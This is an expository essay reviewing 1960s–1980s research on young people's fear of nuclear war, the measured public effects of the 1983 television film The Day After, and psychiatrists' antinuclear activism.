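Most adults seldom thought about nuclear war, but several psychiatrists and psychologists suspected that children found it harder to ignore. In the early 1960s, and again from the late 1970s, researchers questioned tens of thousands of young people about it. Their estimates of the proportion who worried ranged from about a fifth to four fifths, partly because they asked in different ways. Many of the researchers also believed that the threat was damaging children, but hardly anyone tested this.

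### What New York children expected of the future

In an early study, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and her colleagues tried to learn what children expected of the future without prompting them to think of war. They asked the children to imagine the world in about ten years, to say how they would like it to be different, and to make three wishes. *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) reports what 311 New Yorkers aged 10 to 17 wrote between the summer of 1962 and February 1963.

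The children wrote about flying cars, bicycles and trips to the moon, but 218 of them, or 70 percent, also brought up war or peace. A 12-year-old who had just predicted new kinds of transportation wrote, "Maybe there will be no such thing as a world." Only 11 children blamed communism or its leaders for the danger. Most thought that countries, including their own, needed to get along.

Richer children mentioned war more often. Every child in the upper-middle-class group mentioned it, compared with 39 percent of those in the poorest groups, excluding a small and very pessimistic group from Harlem. Yet the poor children who did write about war were at least as gloomy as the rest. Escalona thought many poor children were so occupied with money, school grades and gangs that they had little attention left for war.

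The 70 percent includes children who were hopeful and predicted peace, so it does not measure fear. Some of the children answered in October and November 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis would have made almost anyone think about war. Escalona warned that her sample could not support conclusions even about New York City.

The psychologist Milton Schwebel also collected students' opinions on nuclear war in the early 1960s. Researchers then published little on the subject until after 1980, and public interest was low for roughly the same period.

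### A questionnaire about nothing else

The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack took up the question again in 1978 to find out whether teenagers thought about nuclear weapons at all. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) describes their study and reviews the research that followed. By 1980, Beardslee and Mack had questioned 1,143 high school students in three cities. The first group, in the Boston area, answered in their own words, and the later groups chose from fixed answers. When asked how the threat had affected them, one student wrote, "It has shown me how stupid some adults can be."

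Most of the students were concerned about some aspect of the nuclear threat, and a number were afraid, but few had taken an active political position. Beardslee calls these results preliminary. He and Mack had not sampled schools systematically. They also asked only about nuclear matters, so the students knew what the researchers were interested in and had no chance to show whether they worried more about something else. The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that a Tufts researcher testifying at a congressional hearing ridiculed this neglect of other childhood worries, and that the Harvard psychiatrist Robert Coles doubted children were as terrified as his colleagues believed.

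Longer interviews had the same weakness, since teenagers who have just discussed nuclear war at length may overestimate how often they think about it. Mack, Beardslee and others interviewed 31 Boston teenagers about nuclear weapons, and all 31 said that the weapons affected their lives every day. A few had decided not to have children. *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children* (Richter, 1987) quotes the researchers' impression that some of the teenagers lived "on two different planes," planning normally for the future while expecting destruction. Lifton described a similar double life in adults.

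Researchers knew much less about younger children. In Scammell's *Letters to the Editor* (1987), a medical student's short report in a family practice journal, 54 sixth graders from one Massachusetts town answered a version of Beardslee and Mack's questionnaire. More than two thirds expected a nuclear war in their lifetimes, but few said this had affected their plans. Scammell wondered whether the prospect was too threatening to plan around. A simpler explanation is that eleven-year-olds have few plans to change. For children under 11, Beardslee could cite only videotaped discussions, individual cases and teachers' reports.

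### The rise in worry from 1976 to 1982

The best American evidence came from *Monitoring the Future*, an annual survey of high school seniors run by Jerald Bachman and his colleagues at the University of Michigan. They questioned between 16,662 and 18,924 students a year at about 130 schools in 48 states, asking how often the students worried about each of several national problems, including the chance of nuclear war. Researchers call the item on nuclear war an embedded question, because placing it among other worries keeps respondents from guessing what the study is about.

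Bachman's team found that the share of male high school seniors who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2 percent in 1976 to 31.2 percent in 1982. The share who never worried fell from 19.9 to 4.6 percent, and the change among girls was similar. Over the same period, agreement that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within the students' lifetimes rose from 23.1 to 35.3 percent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 percent among girls. But most seniors in 1982 agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

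The researchers sampled students and asked about their worry in the same way each year, so a change in method cannot explain the increase. The students grew more worried as détente collapsed, much as their parents did.

The Michigan surveys also help check the class differences that Escalona found. Seniors who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46 percent of black seniors expected annihilation, compared with 34 percent of white seniors. These results are compatible with Escalona's because she learned which children thought of war without prompting, while Bachman asked students about it directly. A child with more urgent problems might rarely think about nuclear war but still expect one. This distinction matters for the later dispute over whether only the children of well-off activists were afraid.

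### Nuclear war on a list of worries

John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor compared worry about nuclear war with the ordinary worries of adolescence. In May 1983 they gave 913 students in the Los Angeles and San Jose areas, aged 11 to 19, a list of 20 worries to rate from "not worried" to "very worried." They didn't ask about nuclear war directly until a later part of the questionnaire. The students worried most about a parent's death, then about bad grades, and then about nuclear war, which 58 percent said worried them moderately or a great deal. When the students had to pick their five greatest worries, nuclear war ranked second.

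Goldenring and Doctor presented these results in September 1983 to a House committee that also heard from three children, over the strong objection of its Republican members (Mirga, 1983, *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears*). Their finding is more believable than Beardslee and Mack's because the students could easily have rated nuclear war low. It also suggests that nuclear war was one serious worry among several. Even in this sample, only a third of the students said they often thought about it.

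Swedish researchers adapted the questionnaire for 917 teenagers aged 13 to 15, of whom 42 percent called nuclear war their greatest worry. But only 26 percent thought one would definitely or probably happen in their lifetimes, compared with more than half of the Californians. Worry had not matched expectation among American adults in 1959 either. The Swedes may have worried more about a less likely event because it seemed more terrible, or because their other problems were smaller.

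In 1984, researchers surveyed more than a thousand students in Toronto. About 63 percent rated nuclear war a very important worry, second only to a parent's death. However, only 24 percent felt fear or anxiety about it at least once a week, including 8 percent who felt it almost every day. The 63 percent figure alone could therefore suggest that more of the students were regularly distressed than was the case.

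Few teenagers talked much about nuclear war at home, however worried they were. In California, 51 percent had never discussed it with their parents, and 39 percent had done so only a few times. They learned about it mainly from television, school and newspapers. The Toronto students said their families talked less about nuclear war than about unemployment or career plans, so teenagers' general reticence with their parents may not fully explain the pattern. In Sweden, only 17 percent thought adults were very worried. Beardslee concluded that many young people were alone with their fears. This is one of the better-supported findings in the research because it recurred in several countries.

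### Finland and two Soviet summer camps

Finland belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact and had no nuclear weapons, but its teenagers reported some of the highest levels of fear. Tytti Solantaus and her colleagues added questions about war to a national health survey of 6,851 people aged 12 to 18, with a response rate of 81 percent. They asked the teenagers to write down their three main hopes and three main fears. Eighty-one percent listed war among their fears, far more than listed anything else, but only about a third listed peace among their hopes. Solantaus suggested that peace may have meant little more to them than the absence of war.

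Richter reports a smaller Finnish sample of 2,167, of whom 60 percent put war first. Both sets of figures could be right if he was describing part of the larger survey. He also describes a 1985 study of 3,499 West Germans aged 9 to 18, about half of whom expected their country to be in a nuclear war within fifteen or twenty years.

The comparison between American and Soviet youth attracted the most curiosity. In 1983 the American psychiatrist Eric Chivian and his colleagues, working with Soviet physicians, gave a questionnaire much like Goldenring and Doctor's to 293 Soviet children and interviewed about 50. Almost 90 percent of the Soviet children found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing. They were more pessimistic than American children about surviving a war, but three quarters of them thought one could be prevented, compared with a quarter of the Americans.

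However, all the Soviet children came from two summer camps run by the Pioneers, the state youth organization. At one camp the parents worked at an airport, and at the other the children had earned their places through good grades, sport or citizenship, so neither group was typical of the country. Nearly all the children had also taken part in official peace education. A child who had learned at school that the Soviet government was working to prevent war could repeat this to a visiting foreigner and sincerely believe it. The study is therefore good evidence that some Soviet children knew and cared about nuclear war, which many Americans had doubted, but poor evidence that Soviet children in general were more hopeful.

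### How the question shaped the answer

Daniel Offer and his colleagues in Chicago found a much lower rate of nuclear concern than anyone else. In 1983 and 1984, as part of a broad study of normal adolescence, they interviewed 356 high school juniors and asked a general question about the problems facing the world. About a fifth voiced concern about nuclear issues, a category that included nuclear energy as well as war.

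| Place and sample | What the researchers asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 31 teenagers | Interview about nuclear weapons only | All said the weapons affected their daily lives |
| Toronto, over 1,000 | Rate nine worries on a list | 63% called nuclear war very important |
| California, 913 | Rate 20 worries on a list | 58% were moderately or very worried about nuclear war |
| Finland, 6,851 | Write down three main fears | 81% wrote war |
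| New York, 311 | Describe the world in ten years | 70% mentioned war or peace |
| Toronto, over 1,000 | Write down three greatest worries | 51% wrote war or peace |
| Chicago, 356 | Name problems facing the world | About 20% mentioned nuclear war or energy |

A list reminds people of worries they might not have thought of, and an interview about one subject makes it seem important, so an open question is a better measure of salience. The best test of the difference comes from Toronto, where the same students answered both a list and an open question. Nuclear war worried 63 percent of them when it was on the list, and 51 percent mentioned war or peace in answer to the open question, a difference of only about 12 points.

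It therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the Chicago and Finnish results, which both came from open questions. Offer asked about the world's problems, while Solantaus asked teenagers for three fears about their own lives and futures, which gave them more chances to mention war and a more emotional reason to do so. She also counted fears of any war, not only nuclear war, and the teenagers' grandparents could remember when Finland fought the Soviet Union. Finally, the Finns answered by mail, so they could have read the survey's eight questions about war before writing down their fears, which would partly defeat the purpose of an open question.

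Estimates of how many young people expected a nuclear war varied just as much. When Gallup questioned 514 American teenagers in 1984, 51 percent said one was somewhat likely in their lifetimes and 15 percent said very likely, though "somewhat likely" is an easy answer for someone with no firm opinion. Sheffet, Zutz and colleagues (1988) surveyed 10,720 New Jersey high school students in *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*. Half expected a major nuclear blast, but only a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States and a fifth expected to die in a blast.

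None of these formats gives the true number of worried teenagers, because "worried" can mean anything from a moment's unease to daily fear. The list is probably the best guide for a campaigner who wants to know whether young people will listen. A psychiatrist looking for children in distress would learn more from the Toronto question about daily fear.

### Concern and despair

Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman found a more basic problem with the idea of nuclear anxiety. Using the Michigan surveys from 1975 to 1984, they separated two responses that earlier researchers had usually treated as one. Nuclear concern meant frequent worry about the chance of nuclear war, while nuclear despair meant thinking that annihilation was likely and doubting that humanity would survive. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports a very low correlation between the two.

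The concerned students were more interested in government and other social issues and more confident that political action could work. They also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament. The despairing students had lower self-esteem, distrusted political institutions and showed more signs of poor mental health. Diamond and Bachman described them as more likely to feel "worthless, alienated from their communities, and dissatisfied with life" (quoted in Powell, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, 2023).

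This explains how a single anxiety score can mislead. Suppose concern and despair are uncorrelated and vary equally, and a researcher adds them together. To use invented numbers, let despair have a correlation of 0.30 with poor mental health and concern a correlation of zero. The combined score then has a correlation of

(0.30 + 0) / √2 ≈ 0.21

with poor mental health. The researcher would report that teenagers who were anxious about nuclear war had somewhat worse mental health, although those who worried often were no worse off than anyone else. Now let concern have a correlation of 0.30 with interest in politics and despair one of −0.30. The two cancel out, and nuclear anxiety appears to have nothing to do with politics.

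Ćudina, Živković and colleagues, in *Development and validation of the ANWTS*, describe a 1988 questionnaire for adolescents that also divided nuclear anxiety into fear, the sense of having no future, and powerlessness.

Depression could have caused the despair, rather than the reverse, because a depressed teenager is likely to agree with many gloomy statements, including a prediction of annihilation. In that case, the despair may not have been a response to nuclear weapons. But depression alone does not easily explain why the share of high school seniors expecting annihilation rose by more than half in six years, so events must have had some influence.

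*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, another analysis of the Michigan data, concludes that young people coped mainly by deciding that the danger was not imminent, rather than by becoming fatalistic. It suggests that campaigners would do better to argue that a war could come soon than to describe how terrible it would be. This fits adults' beliefs, since most already expected a nuclear war to be a catastrophe. The finding about coping probably describes most students better than it describes the third or so who expected annihilation in their lifetimes.

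### Were the worried teenagers worse off?

Several researchers found, contrary to their expectations, that worried teenagers had fewer problems than others. In California, the most worried students scored better than other students on questions about self-esteem and adjustment. They also talked more with their parents about nuclear war and were more hopeful about preventing it. Goldenring and Doctor found the same in a second sample of 250 suburban students.

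In Toronto, the more anxious students thought more about their own futures and were more likely to believe they could influence politics. Students who reported no fear felt the most helpless and were the least interested in planning ahead, and the researchers suggested that these students might be the ones at risk. Finnish teenagers who thought they could help prevent war were also more anxious than those who saw no prospect of change. In Chicago, students who raised nuclear issues did not differ from the rest in coping, drug abuse or delinquency.

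By contrast, Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987), in *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war*, studied 270 adolescents in the Midwest and found that those who felt most threatened were also more pessimistic about their own futures and the world's. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. In describing how threatened the adolescents felt, Rudoy and colleagues emphasized whether their subjects thought nuclear war was probable and survivable, which is closer to what Diamond and Bachman called despair, whereas Goldenring and Doctor asked about worry, which is closer to concern.

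These studies do not show that worrying about nuclear war is good for teenagers. Confident students may be more willing to admit to worrying. Students whose parents discuss nuclear war with them may be well adjusted because their parents discuss everything else with them too. The Toronto students who felt afraid every day were younger and poorer than the rest, so their fear does not look like the civic concern of a privileged group. Still, these studies make it difficult to treat worry itself as a symptom, or to assume that children who said they were not worried were fine.

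### The missing evidence of harm

In 1964 Escalona was convinced that uncertainty about humanity's future had a "corrosive and malignant influence" on the development of normal children. She reasoned that children learn how to be adults from the adults around them, who were either avoiding the subject or visibly helpless. She thought adolescents in particular needed an adulthood worth growing into, and that the bomb made it doubtful they would have one.

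This theory is plausible, but her data did not test it, because they consisted of essays about the future and included no measure of the children's development. Many of the children wrote at length and quite sensibly about disarmament and the United Nations, which does not clearly suggest that their development was stunted.

More than twenty years later, Beardslee wrote that no study had shown that the threat caused serious psychopathology, and that no large study had tried to. Some teenagers reported effects on their lives. In Gallup's 1984 survey, 49 percent said the possibility of nuclear war had influenced their plans, and half of those called the influence serious. In Toronto, 24 percent admitted to at least some desire to live for today and forget the future, and 16 percent said they had sought advice at school about their nuclear worries. But researchers had not checked whether such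 teenagers actually saved less, studied less or married later than others.

Another review, *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, also found few studies of young children or families, and criticized the methods of the existing research. In *Sex and drugs and nuclear war*, Wilkins and Lewis (1993) wrote that researchers disagreed about what teenagers' stated fears meant. By then the Cold War was over, and most of the young people surveyed had grown up without researchers contacting them again.

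Two research teams followed teenagers into adulthood. For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) surveyed students at ten Finnish high schools in the weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. They asked how often the students had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. In 1995 they gave those who had agreed to a follow-up a standard screening questionnaire for depression, anxiety and similar problems. They excluded anyone who had used mental health services by 1991, which left 626 people to analyze.

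| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Share above the screening threshold in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

After the researchers allowed for anxious temperament and immature ways of coping, the most fearful group still had about twice the odds of scoring above the threshold as the group with no fear. The difference in shares is smaller, with 42 percent of the most fearful group above the threshold, about 1.7 times the 24 percent in the group with no fear. The threshold was also low enough that more than a third of the women and over a fifth of the men crossed it, so scores above it included a good deal of ordinary distress.

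This is the strongest evidence that fear of nuclear war might harm teenagers, because the researchers measured the fear years before the distress. But they acknowledge that the fear could have been a sign of an existing vulnerability. They also did not ask about other specific fears, so we cannot tell whether teenagers who worried every week about air crashes or cancer would have fared any better. A survey of adults in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, suggests that fear of nuclear war may not be unusual in its link to distress. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) found that fear of conventional war was about as closely associated with probable depression as fear of nuclear war.

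*Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (Boehnke and Wong, 2011) followed young Germans for 21 years, beginning in 1985 when they were about 14. Teenagers who thought the nuclear threat was serious but did not join the peace movement had worse mental health in their mid-thirties than those who became activists. Boehnke and Wong concluded that failing to act on a perceived threat is a long-term risk to mental health. However, the activists had fewer worries about their own lives when the study began. They may have stayed healthier for that reason, or because they had friends in the movement, rather than because they protested.

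Neither follow-up could test Escalona's claim that the threat harmed all children, because every teenager in Finland and West Germany lived under the same threat. Comparing those who feared it with those who did not would miss any harm that both groups had suffered. A researcher could instead compare teenagers from the late 1960s, when fear of nuclear war was low, with those from the early 1980s, when it was high, but these generations also grew up with different divorce rates, job prospects and opinions of their governments.

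## The Day After and what it changed

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Researchers knew weeks in advance that much of the country would see the same frightening images on the same night, so they had a rare chance to separate causes from effects by questioning people before and after. So many researchers did so that Fiske took more of her data from studies of this film than from any other source.

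### How ABC made the film

*‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) traces the idea for *The Day After* to Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, who had just seen *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Stoddard wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary people rather than to presidents and generals, and he insisted that the film was apolitical. The Defense Department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, so the filmmakers did without its help.

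The film was less neutral than Stoddard claimed. Its writer, Edward Hume, relied on books by disarmament campaigners and on studies that stressed how destructive a nuclear war would be. Some of Reagan's officials had been saying such a war would be easy to survive. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around." The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to "call Ronald Reagan a liar."

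For its first hour, the film follows a Kansas City doctor, a farm family preparing for a wedding, and an airman from a nearby missile base, while news reports describe a growing crisis in Germany. Then American missiles rise from their silos, and everyone who sees them knows that Soviet missiles will arrive within about half an hour. The attack lasts roughly three minutes. In the second hour, the survivors sicken and die, and farmers scoff at official advice to scrape off the contaminated topsoil and replant. In the closing text, the filmmakers tell viewers that a real attack would probably be worse.

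Newspapers reported that few advertisers wanted to be associated with *The Day After*. ABC offered to place most of the commercials before the film's nuclear attack, and it kept the buyers' names secret in case conservative groups pressed them to cancel. It eventually sold every slot, though reportedly for less than its asking price of $135,000 for thirty seconds.

### Predictions of panic, conversion and despair

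Campaigners for a nuclear freeze got advance copies of the film and organized viewing parties to recruit new members. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one of them told The New York Times. Conservatives feared she was right. William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria," and the television preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of deterrence.

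People on both sides also worried that the film would make viewers despair. David Gergen, the White House communications director, said it would leave many people feeling hopeless. According to Powell, Josh Baran, who coordinated publicity for antinuclear groups, feared it might do nothing but "depress 60 million people."

The National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch *The Day After* alone. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the American Psychiatric Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of possible psychological harm, and that the federal emergency agency took on extra staff. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear doctors' group, kept the day after the broadcast free for distressed viewers.

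The White House prepared for *The Day After* as it would for a hostile speech. Officials on the National Security Council planned talking points for Reagan's appointees and friendly columnists, and a guide to help military base commanders answer questions. They hoped viewers would conclude that the country needed Reagan's policy of deterrence.

Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan had started a separate campaign about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block the sun and cause crops to fail. He announced the theory in the Sunday magazine *Parade* before his team's paper appeared in a scientific journal, and suggested that readers write to Reagan and the Soviet leader. Other scientists later predicted a milder "nuclear fall," which could still ruin harvests but would probably not kill everyone.

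### The broadcast and the panel

ABC followed the film with a live discussion. George Shultz, the secretary of state, called the film a vivid portrayal of why nuclear war was unacceptable, and said that American policy had been based on that view for decades. When the host, Ted Koppel, asked what ordinary citizens could do, Shultz suggested supporting the president. Koppel put a similar question to Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor, who did not answer it directly. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, asked, "Are we to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" Sagan said that a freeze would be an excellent first step and that a real war would be far worse than the film.

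Reagan wrote privately that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed," but said in public that people had learned nothing new from it.

No panic followed the broadcast, and the crisis hotlines stayed mostly quiet. An operator in the Washington area said callers seemed thoughtful rather than terrified. ABC reported 1,000 calls to its switchboards, about one for every 100,000 viewers, and most callers approved of the film. A University of Kansas student planned to "curl up with my teddy bear and watch the end of the world." The experts who prepared for mass distress had made much the same mistake as Val Peterson and the other civil defense planners of the 1950s, though a film is much less dangerous than an attack.

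Children were also less upset by the film than expected. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner, 1986) reports a random telephone survey of parents with children aged 3 to 18, conducted the night after the broadcast. The film had not been very upsetting overall, and older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this difference because young children react mostly to what they see, while older ones also think about what it means. But parents who kept a child from watching were more likely to have been upset themselves, so the survey may have missed some of the children the film would have upset most.

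### What changed and for how long

The researchers measured several kinds of response, which did not all change together.

| Response | Change after the film | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | People thought about nuclear war more often | Faded after several weeks |
| Images of nuclear war | People expected fewer survivors, less food and medical care, and more chaos | Not established |
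| Viewers' mood | More anxiety, depression and hostility | Less than three days, in a small sample |
| Feelings about nuclear war | More worry and hopelessness, though not in every study | At least two weeks |
| Intentions to act | Rose, especially among viewers | Not established |
| Views on nuclear policy | No measurable change in most studies | Researchers checked from minutes to months later |

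Most of these results come from Fiske's review. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that less educated viewers showed the largest increases in worry and in how often they thought about nuclear war. Stuart Oskamp and his colleagues found that young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. This is what one would expect if the film gave people information, since those who started with the least gained the most.

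The evidence on mood is much thinner. Daniel and colleagues gave 37 people questionnaires immediately before and after they watched the film. The average anxiety score rose from 41 to 55, on a scale from 20 to 80. Nineteen viewers filled in the questionnaires again three days later, when their anxiety was slightly below its level before the film. The other 18 dropped out, and the most upset may have been among them. The sample was also unusual, since the researchers recruited about half of it at a Unitarian church and 13 of the 37 were active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war.

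Men's anxiety rose by 11 points after they watched *The Day After*, compared with 14 points after a film about woodworking shop accidents in an earlier experiment by other researchers. Daniel and colleagues suggested that viewers might have protected themselves from the larger catastrophe through denial, or that a woodworking accident seemed more relevant to their daily lives. The newer group had only 13 men, so the difference may be due to chance.

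Viewers' mood recovered within three days, while their worry about nuclear war lasted at least two weeks. Both can be true because the mood questionnaires asked how people felt when they answered. Someone can be cheerful at that moment and still be more worried than before whenever nuclear war comes up.

### Why policy views stayed the same

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports the best test of the film's immediate political effect. Researchers conducted random telephone surveys across the country on the night of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. The two rounds were so close together that other news is unlikely to have affected the answers. Opinions about armaments and nuclear war did not shift, but Reagan gained support. Crossen and colleagues describe this as a rally-round-the-flag effect, the tendency to back the president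 when the country seems to be in danger.

Reagan may also have gained because the film did not favor any policy. Viewers who saw their country destroyed could conclude that it should have fewer nuclear weapons or that it should deter the Soviet Union more firmly. Shultz appeared right afterwards to recommend deterrence. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour followed two politically active families. The Levys, who favored deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to condition Americans to disarm. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it would slap complacent people in the face and get them involved. Neither family could name a scene that supported or contradicted its views.

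Most Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so there were relatively few left to convert. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, told the Boston broadcaster GBH in 2023 that it caused a "nominal shift" in opinion that already strongly favored disarmament. This can explain why support did not rise much, but not why it stayed where it was. Support could have fallen a long way if viewers had reacted as the film's conservative critics did.

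The film did not prompt much action either. Some viewers called a toll-free antinuclear number or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but Fiske reports that most of them wanted information. She found no flood of calls or letters to the government or the press, although the White House switchboard needed a day to tally its calls.

### Why people who did not watch also changed

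Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. Many of the changes they found occurred in the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Both viewers and non-viewers became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and less eager to survive one, but viewers were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war.

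The most likely explanation is publicity. *The Day After* had been on the cover of Newsweek, and newspapers had described its special effects, the quarrel over its politics and the warnings to parents. People who didn't watch the film on November 20 had still read about nuclear war for weeks and discussed it at work. Feldman and Sigelman found that reading or talking about the film was also associated with thinking more about nuclear war. Oskamp's team attributed the temporary rise in salience to media excitement rather than to the film.

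The publicity around *The Day After* may also have changed people who didn't watch it, which makes it hard to measure the film's effect by comparing viewers with nonviewers. The difference between the groups would show only what watching added, which could be small even if the film and its publicity together had a large effect. People also chose whether to watch, so the two groups probably differed from the start.

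The film's publicity may even have made some nonviewers more favorable to nuclear warfare. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to another 316 students who had not seen it. Steyaert predicted that viewers would become less willing to try to stop a nuclear war, because the film frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Instead, viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while nonviewers became more favorable to nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the publicity made nonviewers think about nuclear war without seeing the film's horrific pictures. This could be right, but most other studies found nothing similar, and students who skipped the most discussed program of the year may have had unusual opinions.

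Publicity may also have made the film more upsetting. Fiske describes an experiment in which the widespread expectation that the film would be disturbing probably added to its emotional impact, although she notes that Schofield and Pavelchak's early results raised doubts about this. If the expectation did have this effect, the organizations that warned viewers caused a little of the distress they were trying to prevent.

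### Did people feel less able to prevent a war?

Fiske concluded that *The Day After* had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was or on their sense of political efficacy. Schofield and Pavelchak, whose early papers she cites, reported in 1989 that the perceived likelihood of war had changed and that the sense of efficacy had fallen.

They mean much the same thing by efficacy, so their definitions do not explain the disagreement. They disagree partly because Fiske was summarizing more than a dozen sources at once. She covers likelihood, efficacy, arms control, defense spending and trust in leaders in a single sentence, which could easily omit a decline found in one household survey. Schofield and Pavelchak thought the film appeared to have had little impact because so many pollsters had asked only about government policies.

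Timing probably explains more. Schofield and Pavelchak conducted their first interviews two weeks before the broadcast, when the publicity was still building. Crossen and colleagues describe surveys that began on the night of the broadcast, after the public had been hearing about the film for weeks. If the publicity had made people feel helpless, it would have done so before the first call, and these surveys would have found no change. Both conclusions could then be right, because people's sense of efficacy may have fallen during the weeks around the film without the film itself having any effect on it.

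On November 23, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on missiles in Europe. Schofield and Pavelchak were among the researchers who found that salience faded after several weeks, so at least some of their interviews must have come after that date. The walkout could have made people feel less able to prevent a war, whether or not they had seen the film. The survey is good evidence that people felt more helpless after the broadcast than two weeks before it, but weaker evidence that the film or its publicity caused the change.

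Overpeck cites a poll in Time in which people thought nuclear war less likely after watching The Day After. If some people became more hopeful and others less so, the national average estimate of the likelihood of war might hardly have changed.

People also became more inclined to act while feeling less able to make a difference, which is odd because activists usually have a strong belief that they can. Perhaps the people who became more inclined to act intended to do very little. Requesting a leaflet doesn't require much faith in politics, and it may appeal most to someone who has just been frightened and doesn't know what else to do.

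### An earlier film about Hiroshima

In 1970, Granberg and Faye studied the effects of another film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. According to Fiske, the film made viewers more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on nuclear policy. The main results for *The Day After* were similar, although the earlier film had far less publicity.

Frightening images can therefore affect people without a national controversy. This is consistent with the evidence that publicity affected nonviewers in 1983, because the articles and news reports described many of the same horrors.

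The earlier study also makes it less likely that policy views stayed the same in 1983 only because Americans were already so worried. Few people were thinking about nuclear war in 1970, and a film about it still did not change viewers' policy views. Fiske thinks such views come mainly from people's values, the groups they belong to and major historical events, and that the media seldom change them.

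### Fear had risen before the film

In The Open University's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023), the historian Luc-André Brunet describes the film as mainly a reflection of the mood of the time. The polls mostly support this view. Powell averaged the results of surveys from 1980 to 1991 and found that the share of people who thought nuclear war was likely or inevitable peaked at about 40 percent in 1982. It was about 39 percent in 1983 and had fallen to 22.5 percent by 1991. The surveys differed in wording and time frame, so the small drop from 1982 to 1983 means little, but expectations of war clearly did not jump after the film.

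Worry about nuclear war peaked later than the expectation of it. Pollsters for Time repeatedly asked Americans the same question about how much they worried about the possibility of nuclear war. The share who worried "a lot" was 51 percent in June 1983, 59 percent in September and 60 percent in December. The most likely cause of the eight-point rise by September is the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner on September 1. The share rose only one more point by December, although the film and the nuclear winter campaign both came between those two polls.

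*The Day After* may still have affected what people considered most urgent. In a December 8 survey, 18 percent of respondents chose nuclear war as the country's top concern, twice the average for the year. Even then, 52 percent chose the economy.

The most likely lasting effect of The Day After was that more Americans wished not to survive a nuclear war. In the Los Angeles Times poll, the share who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53 percent in March 1982 to 63 percent in November 1985. Researchers had found the same shift after both films, but the polls were more than three years apart, and Sagan's warning in that period that survivors would freeze in the dark may also have contributed to the rise.

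## Psychiatrists as activists and the dispute over their research

Several of the researchers who measured young people's fear of nuclear war also campaigned against nuclear weapons. John Mack, who surveyed teenagers with William Beardslee, testified to Congress about children's fears and wrote the opening of a school curriculum on nuclear war. Critics accused such researchers of finding the fear they were looking for, and some thought the campaign was frightening the children it meant to protect. By the mid-1980s, a number of campaigners also doubted whether scaring people did any good.

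### How the professions entered the debate

Psychiatrists took an interest in the bomb soon after Hiroshima, but at first they mostly wanted to help people adjust to it. Zwigenberg describes how ambitious they were. Brock Chisholm, a Canadian psychiatrist who became the first director of the World Health Organization, said in 1946 that "the world was sick." The psychologist Abraham Maslow thought that either psychologists, broadly defined, would save the world or nobody would. By the 1960s many psychiatrists had turned against the governments they had hoped to advise and were resisting official efforts to make nuclear weapons seem normal.

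The Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry's *Psychiatric aspects of the prevention of nuclear war* (1964) dates from this later period. It had chapters on the psychological causes of the arms race, on dehumanization, on distorted perceptions, and on deterrence and civil defense. In the same year, Escalona (1964) introduced her study of New York children by calling such research "a secondary response to the actual threat to survival."

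In 1977 the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological and social effects of nuclear developments, and Mack and Beardslee carried out their surveys for it. A year later the Australian pediatrician Helen Caldicott revived Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had been dormant for much of the 1970s. Its members argued that doctors could do almost nothing for the victims of a nuclear war and therefore had to help prevent one. The Harvard Crimson cites an estimate by Herbert Abrams of Harvard Medical School that fewer than half of Americans would survive the blast and heat of a full-scale war, and that the war would destroy 80 percent of the medical resources for treating the injured.

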